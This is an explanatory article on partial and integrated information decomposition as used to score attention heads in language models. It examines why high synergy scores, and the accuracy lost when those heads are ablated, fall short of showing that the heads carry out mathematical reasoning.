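# Testing information-decomposition scores against accuracy loss in reasoning models

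## What are the two kinds of evidence?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network while it produces its output. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, write text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. Researchers don't yet know whether a particular part of such a model does the reasoning in a maths problem or whether the work is spread over the whole network. In 2026 two groups studied this using information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They scored the parts of several models by how the parts' activity shares or combines information, then damaged the high-scoring parts to see whether the models got worse at mathematics.

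Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, gave openly available models ten questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They recorded how active each attention head was while a model wrote out its solutions, and used the recordings to score each head. Then they switched heads off in order of score and counted how many GSM8K problems the model still solved. The model lost accuracy fastest when the heads that scored as combining information were switched off first.

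A head's information-decomposition score and the accuracy lost when that head is switched off are different kinds of evidence, and they support different claims.

### Layers, heads and experts

All the models at issue are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector that it receives; it adds something to it. The running total that passes from layer to layer is the residual stream. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues,

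$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

where $h_l$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the contributions of the layer's two halves.

The term $a_l$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. For example, one head might fetch the price of a pencil from the question when the model has to multiply by that price. The term $m_l$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Some models replace the single MLP with a set of alternative blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The earlier of the two main studies, *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas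 and colleagues, 2026), scored experts in one such model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, and attention heads in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

A model runs through its layers again for each new token of its answer, so every head produces a new output vector at each step. Both studies reduce that vector to its length (the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A head's part in a 100-token answer becomes a series of 100 numbers, which measure the strength of the head's output but not its content. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues list this simplification among their study's limitations.

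### Mutual information

The score starts from mutual information, which measures how far knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two variables $X$ and $Y$ it is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The fraction compares how often $x$ and $y$ occur together with how often they would if $X$ and $Y$ were independent. If the variables are independent, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the sum are both 0. If $X$ is a fair coin and $Y$ is a second coin that always lands the same way as the first, the sum is one bit (with logarithms to base 2), because seeing one coin reveals how the other landed.

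Swapping $X$ and $Y$ doesn't change the formula, so mutual information has no direction. Two heads whose outputs grow and shrink together have high mutual information whether one feeds into the other or both respond to digits in the text without affecting each other.

The two studies apply the measure to pairs of heads. They calculate how much information the two heads' activity at one step gives about their activity at the next, then divide that information into kinds. Redundancy is information that each head carries on its own, and synergy is information available only from observing both together. A head's synergy and redundancy scores are averages over all the pairs that contain it.

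### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This is easy because the residual stream is a sum, so researchers can remove one term and run the later layers on what remains. Zhang and colleagues set a head's slices of the weight matrices to zero and restore the original weights afterwards. In their accuracy test, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues instead add random noise to the weights of the chosen heads or experts, which distorts their contributions rather than removing them. Both methods are interventions because the researchers change the component themselves and observe the effect.

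Ablation is older than the information scores. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of the technique, Voita and colleagues ablated each of the 48 heads of a six-layer translation model in 2019 and found that translation quality dropped substantially for 17 of them.

### From a pattern to a reasoning part

To get from a score to the conclusion that certain heads do a model's reasoning, one has to establish three claims about those heads:

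- The pattern claim: the component's activity has a certain statistical pattern, such as high synergy with other components.
- The dependence claim: the model's answers depend on the component, so that damage to it makes them worse.
- The reasoning claim: the component carries out the reasoning, or some definite step of it.

The score bears on the pattern claim and the accuracy test on the dependence claim. Neither of them alone establishes the reasoning claim.

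A model can contain a clear pattern without depending on it, and can depend on parts that show no clear pattern. In the translation model that Voita and colleagues analyzed, some heads with readable attention patterns were dispensable, while some with obscure patterns were critical. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) studied latent reasoning models, which carry out their intermediate steps in hidden vectors instead of written words. Earlier researchers had noticed that one such model, Coconut, seems to hold several routes through a graph at once and then settle on the right one, as a search algorithm would. Aswal and colleagues reproduced this pattern, but also found it in a control model that lacked the feedback loop that was supposed to produce it. Removing the hidden steps altogether barely changed Coconut's accuracy on the graph task, from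 98.0% to 97.8%. On arithmetic, where they saw little sign of several candidates at once, the same removal cut accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. The pattern they studied is not synergy and the models are small, so the result does not count directly against the information scores.

A model's accuracy can also depend on a component that does no reasoning. For example, if a head only keeps the model on the topic of the question, switching it off could make the answers wrong even though the head does no arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that their interventions "support functional importance" but do not fully specify the algorithm that the components implement.

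*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung is association (does A go along with B?), the next is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the highest is counterfactuals (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. The paper's running example is refusal, when a model declines to answer a harmful request. If activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that effect for the prompts tested. They still can't claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism, because other pathways in the model might also produce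 refusals.

The pattern claim belongs on the lowest rung of the ladder and the dependence claim on the middle one. The synergy score is, if anything, weaker evidence about behaviour than the association in the refusal example, where the activations at least predict something the model does. A synergy score measures how heads relate to each other and doesn't take into account whether the model solved the problem. The reasoning claim has no exact counterpart on the ladder, because it concerns which computation a component performs as well as whether the output would have changed.

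Researchers often word their findings more strongly than the evidence allows. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method behind them supports. They graded claims largely by their verbs ("encodes", "mediates"), and they acknowledge that some of the excess may be habit of speech. In the literature on synergy, Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, distinguish five grades of evidence (detection, localization, causal identification, control and prediction). Yet they call the high-synergy components "causally necessary" for capabilities that demand integration, based on the ablation result from a study Rosas co-authored. That result supports a narrower claim, that accuracy on these problems fell further when those components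 were damaged in this way than when other components were damaged equally.

### What makes the accuracy test separate

In both main studies, the researchers finish scoring before they damage the models. Zhang and colleagues draw their ten questions at random from the GSM8K test set and let the intact model answer each in up to 2,048 tokens, always taking the most probable next token. They say these runs are meant to provide representative recordings, not to estimate accuracy. The score calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so a fluent wrong solution counts as much as a right one.

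Zhang and colleagues measure accuracy in separate runs. They rank the heads by synergy score minus redundancy score, leaving out the first and last layers to focus on internal computation rather than input and output handling. They then ablate more and more heads, either from the top of the ranking, from the bottom, or at random. At each stage, the ablated model generates new answers to GSM8K questions, and they compare the final number in each answer with the reference answer.

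Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use materials for their scores that differ more from those in their accuracy test. The scores come from 100-token responses to 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories. The prompts range from correcting "He go to school every day" to inventing a sport for Mars, and only one category is numerical. They describe everything up to this point as "purely observational". For the accuracy test, they use MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and add noise to the quarter of heads ranked most synergistic, to the redundant heads, or to random ones.

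The accuracy test is a separate test because it requires changing the model and knowing the correct answers, whereas computing the scores requires neither. A researcher could also run the ablations with a ranking from any other source, or with none.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for finding the important parts of a model, reports that interventions give the strongest support for causal claims but need many repeated runs. Measures based on activation size take little compute, but they are mainly correlational, and a component with a large activation may not be causally necessary. The survey recommends using these measures to choose which components to test with interventions. Synergy scores track how activation sizes vary together rather than how large they are, but they come from the same kind of recording and suit the same use.

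Some synergy scores are themselves computed from interventions. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) computes synergy between ten attention heads of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, by removing heads in combination and measuring how far the model's preference for the right one of two names in a sentence shrinks. A high score is therefore already evidence that the model depends on those heads. Some of the heads hardly matter when removed alone, and their contribution shows only when they are removed in pairs. Readers who see a head called "synergistic" have to check which of the two procedures produced the label.

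"Redundant" also has more than one meaning. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, defines a head as causally redundant if replacing its output barely changes the combined output of the attention heads. A head is information redundant if its information content barely changes when image or text tokens come in. Both definitions differ somewhat from the redundancy in the scores described above, which is information that two heads each carry. A head can be redundant in that last sense and still be necessary, for instance if the model needs every head that carries the information to work in order to answer correctly.

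Finally, the score and the accuracy loss are measured by separate procedures but may not be statistically independent. Zhang and colleagues use GSM8K for both, and in both studies the two measurements come from the same model, so a single property of a head can influence both. Depth is the obvious candidate, because the high-synergy heads sit mostly in the middle layers, and damage there might hurt accuracy regardless of the heads' synergy.

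## How does information decomposition pick out components?

The mutual information between two heads' activity now and their activity one step later is a single total. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) proposed partial information decomposition (PID) to separate the information either head would give alone from the information only the pair gives.

### Two sources and one target

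PID divides up the information that several sources give about one target. With two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a target $Y$, there are four parts: the redundancy (Red), the unique information that only one of the sources gives ($\text{Unq}_1$ and $\text{Unq}_2$), and the synergy (Syn). The parts have to satisfy three equations:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1 + \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

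$$I(X_1;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1$$

$$I(X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_2$$

Researchers can estimate the three quantities on the left from data, but there are four unknowns on the right. If they also settle the redundancy, the rest follows by subtraction, and the synergy comes out as

$$\text{Syn} = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) + \text{Red}$$

The data therefore determine only the difference between synergy and redundancy, so a definition that finds 0.1 bits more redundancy in a data set also finds 0.1 bits more synergy there.

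In two extreme cases, the choice of definition makes no difference, as long as no part may be negative. In one, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent flips of a fair coin, written as 0 or 1, and $Y$ is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they agree. Seeing one flip leaves even odds on $Y$, so each source alone gives 0 bits, and the redundancy and both unique parts must be 0. Both flips together determine $Y$, so they give 1 bit, all of it synergy.

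Let $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$ be three copies of the same fair coin flip. Each source alone gives 1 bit about $Y$, and the two together still give only 1 bit. The synergy is therefore $1 - 1 - 1 + \text{Red}$, which is negative unless the redundancy is at least 1 bit. The redundancy can't exceed 1 bit either, because a single source gives only that much. So the redundancy is exactly 1 bit, and the unique information and synergy are both zero.

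Most real cases lie somewhere in between, and there the definition matters. Williams and Beer define redundancy as the least information that any source gives about each outcome of the target, averaged over the outcomes:

$$\text{Red} = \sum_{y} p(y)\, \min\{I(Y{=}y;X_1),\, I(Y{=}y;X_2)\}$$

Here $I(Y{=}y;X_1)$ is the average amount by which $X_1$ reduces the surprise of the outcome $y$. In one of Williams and Beer's examples, $Y$ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. One source reveals only whether $Y$ is 2, and the other reveals only whether $Y$ is 1. Each source alone gives 0.918 bits about $Y$, and the two together give 1.585. For every outcome, the less informative source narrows the possibilities from three to two, which gives 0.585 bits, so the redundancy is 0.585 bits. The two unique parts and the synergy are then 0.333 bits each.

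A simpler definition, the minimum-mutual-information rule, skips the comparison outcome by outcome and takes the smaller of the two totals:

$$\text{Red} = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}$$

In the same example, this rule gives a redundancy of 0.918 bits and no unique information. The synergy doubles to 0.667 bits, although the data are the same.

The two main studies state different formulas for redundancy under the same symbol, $I_{min}$. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give Williams and Beer's formula, while Zhang and colleagues give the simpler rule. Both groups ran publicly available code, but only Zhang and colleagues state that they set it to the rule in their paper, so it is unclear whether the two studies calculated redundancy differently or only described it differently.

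Mathematicians haven't settled on one definition. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that, with more than two sources, no measure of redundancy can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms, keep every part non-negative and also meet another plausible condition, the identity axiom. The proof uses three sources, so it doesn't rule out a satisfactory definition for pairs of heads.

### Two heads and their next step

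PID has one target, but two heads have two next states. Researchers could lump these together as a single target, but then they couldn't tell whether the information ends up in one head, in both, or only in the pair. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, solved this by dividing up the future in the same way as the past. Their integrated information decomposition (ΦID) starts from the time-delayed mutual information,

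$$I(X^1_t, X^2_t;\; X^1_{t+1}, X^2_{t+1})$$

which measures how much the state of the pair at step $t$ reveals about its state at step $t+1$. At each of the two steps, information can be redundant, unique to head 1, unique to head 2, or synergistic. That makes $4 \times 4 = 16$ combinations, which Mediano and colleagues call atoms. For example, $\text{Unq}_1 \to \text{Red}$ is information that only head 1 carries at one step and both heads carry at the next. The two main studies use only two of the sixteen atoms. They take $\text{Syn} \to \text{Syn}$ as their measure of synergy and $\text{Red} \to \text{Red}$ as their measure of redundancy.

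Mediano and colleagues give an example of a system that contains only $\text{Syn} \to \text{Syn}$ information. Two bits take new random values at every step, but their parity never changes, so they either always match or always differ. Knowing one bit doesn't help predict the next state of either bit, but knowing both gives the parity, which is 1 bit of information about the next pair. The usual measures of information stored in one part, or transferred from one part to another, are zero for this system.

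Zhang and colleagues call the $\text{Syn} \to \text{Syn}$ value a composition score, which suggests that the heads combine information. Mediano and colleagues class this atom as storage, because the information is joint at both steps. Information that two heads first held separately and then only jointly would appear in other atoms, such as $\text{Red} \to \text{Syn}$ or $\text{Unq}_1 \to \text{Syn}$. Neither study scores heads on those atoms.

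To calculate the atoms, one begins with quantities that overlap. What head 1 reveals about the next step includes whatever is redundant with head 2, and what the pair reveals includes everything. Mediano and colleagues arrange the possibilities in a lattice, a partial ordering with redundancy at the bottom, the two single heads above it and the pair at the top. They do the same for the next step. If $\alpha$ stands for a place in the ordering at step $t$ and $\beta$ for a place at step $t+1$, the cumulative quantity $I_\cap^{\alpha \to \beta}$ is the sum of the atom at that place and all the atoms below it. Möbius inversion undoes the sum. Working up from the bottom, it subtracts from each cumulative quantity the atoms already found below it:

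$$\text{atom at } (\alpha,\beta) = I_\cap^{\alpha \to \beta} - \text{sum of the atoms below } (\alpha,\beta)$$

Sixteen atoms need sixteen equations. Nine come from ordinary mutual informations between one head or both now and one head or both at the next step. Six more come from PID redundancies with a single target, once someone has chosen a definition for those. The last equation concerns the double redundancy, the information that either head carries now and that either head will carry at the next step. It needs a definition of its own. Zhang and colleagues extend the minimum-mutual-information rule to cover it:

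$$I_\cap^{\alpha \to \beta} = \min_{A \in \alpha,\, B \in \beta} I(X^A_t; X^B_{t+1})$$

The double redundancy is then the smallest of the four values that link one head now to one head at the next step.

Suppose that all four of these single-to-single values are 0.10 bits. Suppose also that the pair gives 0.15 bits about either head's next state, that either head gives 0.15 bits about the pair's next state, and that the pair gives 0.40 bits about the pair's next state. Because the two heads have identical values, the rule assigns no unique information to either of them, and only four atoms can be above zero:

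- $\text{Red} \to \text{Red}$ is the smallest single-to-single value, 0.10 bits.
- $\text{Red} \to \text{Syn}$ is what one head reveals about the next pair beyond that: $0.15 - 0.10 = 0.05$ bits.
- $\text{Syn} \to \text{Red}$ is what the pair reveals about one head's next state beyond that: again $0.15 - 0.10 = 0.05$ bits.
- $\text{Syn} \to \text{Syn}$ is the remainder: $0.40 - 0.10 - 0.05 - 0.05 = 0.20$ bits.

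This pair would count as 0.20 in both heads' synergy scores and 0.10 in their redundancy scores. Neither score includes the two mixed atoms.

The formulas work for any joint distribution of the two steps, whether or not anyone has intervened in the system. Mediano and colleagues point out that atoms computed from observations generally measure how well the present predicts the next step, while atoms computed from interventions can have a causal meaning. Both studies of language models use observations.

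### From recordings to a ranking

The researchers first need a time series for every head. Both studies use the length of the head's output at each generated token. If head $h_i$ gives token $s$ the weight $w_s$ and fetches the vector $v_s$ from it, the head's activity at step $t$ is

$$a(h_i,t) = \Big\lVert \sum_{s} w_s\, v_s \Big\rVert_2$$

The sum runs over all the tokens so far. The weights add up to 1 and come from comparing the current token's query vector with the key vector of each token in the sum.

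Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded this activity over 60 responses of 100 tokens each, which gave 6,000 steps per head. Their prompts covered simple arithmetic, grammar, parts of speech, common sense, imaginative writing and social situations. Zhang and colleagues used ten GSM8K solutions of up to 2,048 tokens each, which gave at most 20,480 steps.

Next, Zhang and colleagues standardise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that heads with large outputs don't dominate. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues don't mention this step. The omission is probably harmless, because shifting or rescaling a variable doesn't change mutual information.

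The decomposition then runs on every pair of heads. A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs. Zhang and colleagues use a delay of one token and a Gaussian estimator, which treats the activities as normally distributed and so takes all the information from their correlations. For two variables with correlation $\rho$, the estimate is

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$$

The single-to-single value of 0.10 bits in the worked example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36.

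A Gaussian estimator can't detect every kind of synergy. In the exclusive-or example, neither coin flip correlates with the target, so its estimate of the information would be zero. It can detect synergy when a weighted sum or difference of two heads' activity predicts more than either head does. Suppose one head's activity is a useful signal plus a fluctuation, and another head's activity is the fluctuation alone. The second head seems useless by itself, but subtracting its activity from the first head's recovers the signal. High synergy in Zhang and colleagues' results is therefore closer to this subtraction than to a logical operation on two inputs.

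The one-token delay also limits what the decomposition can capture. Mediano and colleagues note that a decomposition between two time points captures everything carried forward only if the next state depends on the present state alone. A language model doesn't meet that condition when its heads are reduced to their output lengths, because the heads can attend to all earlier tokens.

Each head now has one synergy value and one redundancy value for every partner. Its score is the average over the other $N-1$ heads:

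$$S(h_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} S(h_i,h_j)$$

A head that has moderate synergy with all its partners can get the same score as one that has strong synergy with a few and none with the rest.

Finally, the researchers combine the two scores into one order. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues rank the heads by synergy, rank them again by redundancy, and subtract the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. Zhang and colleagues subtract the scores themselves. The two methods can disagree, as they do for these three invented heads, where rank 3 is the highest:

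| Head | Synergy (bits) | Redundancy (bits) | Difference of ranks | Difference of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.50 | 3 − 3 = 0 | −0.47 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2 − 1 = 1 | −0.28 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −0.39 |

Subtracting ranks gives the two scores equal weight and orders the heads B, A, C. Subtracting the raw scores gives B, C, A, which puts the head with the most synergy last, because redundancy varies ten times as much as synergy among these heads and so determines the order.

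Ranking has a drawback too, because it discards the amounts of synergy and redundancy. The rank differences in a model always add up to zero, so unless every head's two ranks are the same, some heads will count as synergistic even if the whole model has hardly any synergy. With raw scores, a positive difference means that the head has more synergy than redundancy in bits, which is not true of any of the three invented heads.

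### Where the synergistic heads sit

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the rank differences within each layer. In the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models they examined, the average is low in the early layers, peaks around the middle and falls again towards the output. The experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite show the same pattern, but an untrained network does not. The researchers call the middle layers the synergistic core and the outer layers the redundant periphery. They relate this division to earlier findings that the first layers assemble tokens into larger units and the last layers prepare the next token.

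To compare models of different sizes, they rescaled depth and average rank to run from 0 to 1. The resulting curves show where synergy is relatively high in each model but not by how much. A model whose middle layers were only slightly more synergistic than its other layers would have the same peak height as a model with a large difference.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Qwen3-8B-Base, their main case. Their other models fit it less neatly:

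- In Qwen3-4B-Base, the synergistic heads are concentrated in the early-to-middle layers.
- In Qwen3-14B-Base, they form a broader band, also in the early-to-middle range.
- In Llama-3.1-8B, synergistic and redundant heads alternate across the intermediate layers.
- In Gemma 3 12B, the synergistic region is wide and noisy. Zhang and colleagues label this model as the base version in some places and the instruction-tuned version in others.

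The researchers count all five models as showing the same pattern because they require only that the synergistic heads be concentrated away from the outermost layers, which is a much weaker claim than a peak in the middle. They also explain the deviations after the fact, and their explanations cite opposite causes. They suggest that synergy begins early in the 4B model because it has fewer layers, but they attribute the 14B model's broad early-to-middle band to its having more layers.

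The map also changes with what the researchers record. Zhang and colleagues scored whole layers of Qwen3-8B-Base as well as single heads. When they used only the MLP outputs, the balance shifted gradually with depth, and synergy grew stronger towards the later intermediate layers. Adding the attention output produced a clearer peak in the middle to later-middle layers. A researcher who wants to damage the synergistic part of a new model would therefore have to score that model's heads, because "middle layers" is too vague to identify them.

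### The brain studies behind the method

Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022) introduced the scoring method and the idea of a synergistic core in a brain-imaging paper, *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*. According to *Gradients of O-information highlight synergy and redundancy in physiological applications*, a later paper on related measures, they decomposed the activity of every pair among 232 brain regions in people at rest. Redundancy was most prominent in sensory and motor regions, while synergy was relatively stronger in the association cortex, which lies between the two in the processing hierarchy. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* describes the high-synergy regions as especially responsible for complex human cognition.

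Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treat attention heads as the counterpart of brain regions. They reuse the two atoms and the averaging over partners, and they compare the model's input and output layers with the sensory and motor cortex. Luppi, Mediano and Rosas co-wrote the brain study, the paper that introduced ΦID and the language-model study, so the similar maps don't come from unconnected groups. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of analysis but say their claims are purely computational and imply no biological equivalence.

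Brain activity unfolds in physical time, but a transformer's computation proceeds through both layers and tokens, so the analogy required choosing what counts as a time step. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues chose to count each generated token as one step.

Using next activity as the target also makes more sense for a brain at rest than for a model solving a maths problem. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* distinguishes extrinsic information, which links sensory signals to behaviour, from intrinsic information, which is present in the brain's spontaneous activity. A person resting in a scanner has no task and gives no answer to use as a target, so researchers can instead measure how well the brain's present activity predicts its next state. The model does produce an answer, but both language-model studies still used the heads'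 next activity as the target.

### Synergy about an answer

Other researchers have used the model's answer as the target. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, studied 26 models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. Their two sources are the model's internal representations of the image and of the text. Synergy here is information about the model's answer that comes only from the image and text together. They don't use a time series or score individual heads.

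To find out what each source contributes alone, Xiu and colleagues replace the other source's representation with random noise and record how the model's choice changes. Their scores therefore depend partly on interventions, but these change the inputs rather than components of the model. As in the two studies of attention heads, the scores don't depend on the correct answers.

They also define synergy differently. They consider all the probability distributions $Q$ that preserve each source's own relation to the answer but may change how the two sources occur together. Synergy is the amount by which the real joint information exceeds the smallest amount that any of these distributions gives:

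$$\text{Syn} = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - \min_{Q} I_Q(X_1,X_2;Y)$$

This definition also gives 1 bit of synergy for exclusive-or. But in the example where $Y$ is 0, 1 or 2, $Y$ determines the values of both sources, so no other distribution is possible and the synergy is zero. Williams and Beer's formula gives 0.333 bits for the same example, and the minimum-mutual-information rule gives 0.667.

With this measure, Xiu and colleagues found that synergy made up a larger share of the information on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, than on PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions. On PMC-VQA, models relied more on the text alone. These results describe what a task demands and how a model uses its inputs, so they can't confirm or contradict the layer maps of Urbina-Rodriguez and Zhang and their colleagues, which measure something else.

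## Why is a high score not proof that reasoning depends on a component?

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use stereoscopic vision as their example of synergy. People judge depth partly by comparing the slightly different images in their two eyes. With one eye closed, they can't make that comparison, but they still see the objects that were visible to both eyes. Similarly, removing either of two attention heads destroys any information the heads hold only jointly, but not information that each head holds a copy of. This is why the researchers expect damage to synergistic heads to impair a model most.

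### The fragility argument

PID makes the argument exact. Suppose two heads, $X_1$ and $X_2$, give information about a target $Y$. Without $X_2$, only the information from $X_1$ alone remains, so the loss is

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) = \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

The loss from removing one source doesn't reflect redundant information, because the remaining sources still carry it. Removing one of the three identical coin flips loses nothing, while removing one flip in the exclusive-or example loses the whole bit.

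In both studies, $Y$ is the pair's own output lengths at the next token, so the equation means only that someone who could no longer see one of the heads would predict those lengths less well. If $Y$ were the model's answer, a high synergy score would imply that losing a head harms the answer. With the lengths as $Y$, that conclusion also requires assuming that later layers use the same information to work out the answer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe their ablation results as agreeing with theoretical predictions about the fragility of synergy, but the theory predicts lower accuracy only if this assumption holds.

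The equation also covers the removal of a single head, while the accuracy tests damage many heads at once. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reason that damage to redundant heads should have little effect because redundancy provides robustness, which is true as long as one copy of the information survives. But the most redundant heads share information with many others, so a large set of them may include every copy. With three identical flips, removing both sources loses the full bit. If a model tolerates damage to its redundant heads, either copies exist outside the damaged set or the answers didn't depend on the information.

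### Counterexamples

Here is a pair of heads with a high synergy score and no effect on the answer. Let their output lengths, measured from their averages, be

$$X^1_t = s_t + n_t, \qquad X^2_t = s_t - n_t$$

The signal $s_t$ has a variance of 1 and changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 from one token to the next. The noise $n_t$ has a variance of 9 and is drawn independently at each token. Each length alone is mostly noise, but adding the two lengths cancels the noise and leaves the signal. With the Gaussian estimator and the minimum-mutual-information rule, this pair has 1.08 bits of $\text{Syn} \to \text{Syn}$ information and only 0.006 bits of $\text{Red} \to \text{Red}$.

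Both heads could write along directions in the residual stream that no later layer uses. Removing the heads would then leave the answer unchanged apart from a slight rescaling, which occurs because transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it. The score would still be the same as for a pair that later layers use, because the recordings contain only the lengths of the heads' own outputs.

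A head's score is an average over all its partners, so one such pair would not put a head at the top of the ranking, but a larger group would. If half of a group of heads followed $s_t + n_t$ and the other half followed $s_t - n_t$, each head would have high synergy with the other half, and its average synergy would be about 0.54 bits.

A component can also score zero even though reasoning depends on it. For example, a head might copy a digit from the question into the calculation by writing one of ten vectors that point in different directions but have the same length. Because the lengths are equal, the head's recorded activity is constant. A constant carries no information, so the head's synergy and redundancy are both zero. If a researcher removed the head, the model would lose the digit and get the sum wrong. Neither ranking method would flag this head, because it comes last for both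 synergy and redundancy, which makes the difference between its ranks and the difference between its scores zero.

In a real model the length would vary a little. The score would then describe those variations, however small, even though they have nothing to do with the digit.

Both studies can also miss a head's work because they record the lengths of head outputs only while the model writes its response. A head that gathers the numbers while the model reads the question, and does little afterwards, barely shows up in those recordings. Zeroing the head's weights would still remove that work.

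These heads are hypothetical, and trained models may contain few pure cases of them. They show that a high score and a large loss of accuracy can each occur without the other, but not how often this happens.

### Errors in the estimates

Even if the missing premise were true, the estimated scores could rank heads in the wrong order, partly because both studies decompose pairs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss interactions among larger groups of heads, or between attention and the MLPs. For example, if three bits take new random values at every step but their parity never changes, any two of them behave like independent coin flips. All the pairwise scores are then zero, yet the three bits together carry 1 bit into the next step. Decomposing larger groups directly is rarely practical because the number of atoms grows faster than exponentially with the number of sources, as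 Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*.

The ranking of heads can also depend on how redundancy is defined. Zhang and colleagues rank heads by the difference between synergy and redundancy. In PID, this difference is the same under every definition. In ΦID, the double redundancy cancels out of the difference between $\text{Syn} \to \text{Syn}$ and $\text{Red} \to \text{Red}$, but the six single-target redundancies do not. A new definition could change those six by different amounts for different pairs, and so reorder the heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues subtract ranks instead of scores, so they don't get even this partial cancellation. Both groups present rankings under one definition, so nobody knows how much another would change the order.

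Short recordings bias the scores toward synergy. Two unrelated series almost always show some correlation by chance, and the Gaussian formula turns any correlation, positive or negative, into positive information. If two heads' output lengths are pure noise, unrelated to each other and to their own past, their synergy and redundancy should both be zero. But when estimated from 100 tokens, the minimum-mutual-information rule gives tiny positive values on average, about 0.005 bits for synergy and 0.001 bits for redundancy.

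The error grows if activity changes slowly. When two unrelated series each have a correlation of 0.9 from one token to the next, 100 tokens provide about as much evidence about the relation between them as 10 independent observations. Chance correlations of 0.3 are then typical, and each counts as about 0.07 bits of information. A ranking could therefore partly reflect how smoothly each head's activity changes.

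Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues average their values over time and prompts. If they decomposed each 100-token response separately, averaging the 60 results would reduce the random scatter but not the bias, because chance correlations inflate every information estimate. Zhang and colleagues allow longer answers but keep any pair with at least five time steps. Five steps contain only four transitions, too few to fit a Gaussian to four variables. Solutions to GSM8K problems are rarely that short, so the low threshold probably made little difference.

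### Synergy and total information

Another error would remain even with unlimited data. Liardi and colleagues found that the balance of synergy and redundancy depends on how much information there is in total. They set up a simple system with two correlated sources and a target,

$$T = 0.5X + 0.5Y + \text{noise}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ each have a variance of 20 and a covariance of 10. The way the sources combine stays fixed, and only the noise changes. One would expect noise to reduce the information without changing its character, but it changes both:

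| Noise variance | Total (bits) | Redundancy (bits) | Synergy (bits) | Synergy as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.101 | 0.074 | 0.027 | 26% |

The system goes from mostly synergistic to mostly redundant. The usual correction, dividing each part by the total, doesn't help because the shares also change. Liardi and colleagues then generated 10,000 random systems at each of two levels of total information. Most systems contained mainly unique information at 1 nat (1.44 bits), while synergy clearly dominated at 3 nats.

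One remedy is to compare a system with random ones that have the same total information. The method decomposes the real system, then generates many random systems, adjusting the noise in each until its total information matches. The normalised synergy is the real system's rank among these null models, so a value of 0.9 means that it has more synergy than 90% of them. In three artificial systems, built to have mainly redundant, unique or synergistic information, the normalised values matched the intended type at every noise level.

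The correction changed the conclusion on real data. The reanalysis used magnetic recordings of brain activity from people who had taken ketamine, LSD or psilocybin, each compared with a placebo. The raw values of synergy and every other part of the decomposition fell under all three drugs because the total fell. Dividing by the total made most differences statistically insignificant. Measured against the null models, synergy rose and redundancy fell under all three drugs.

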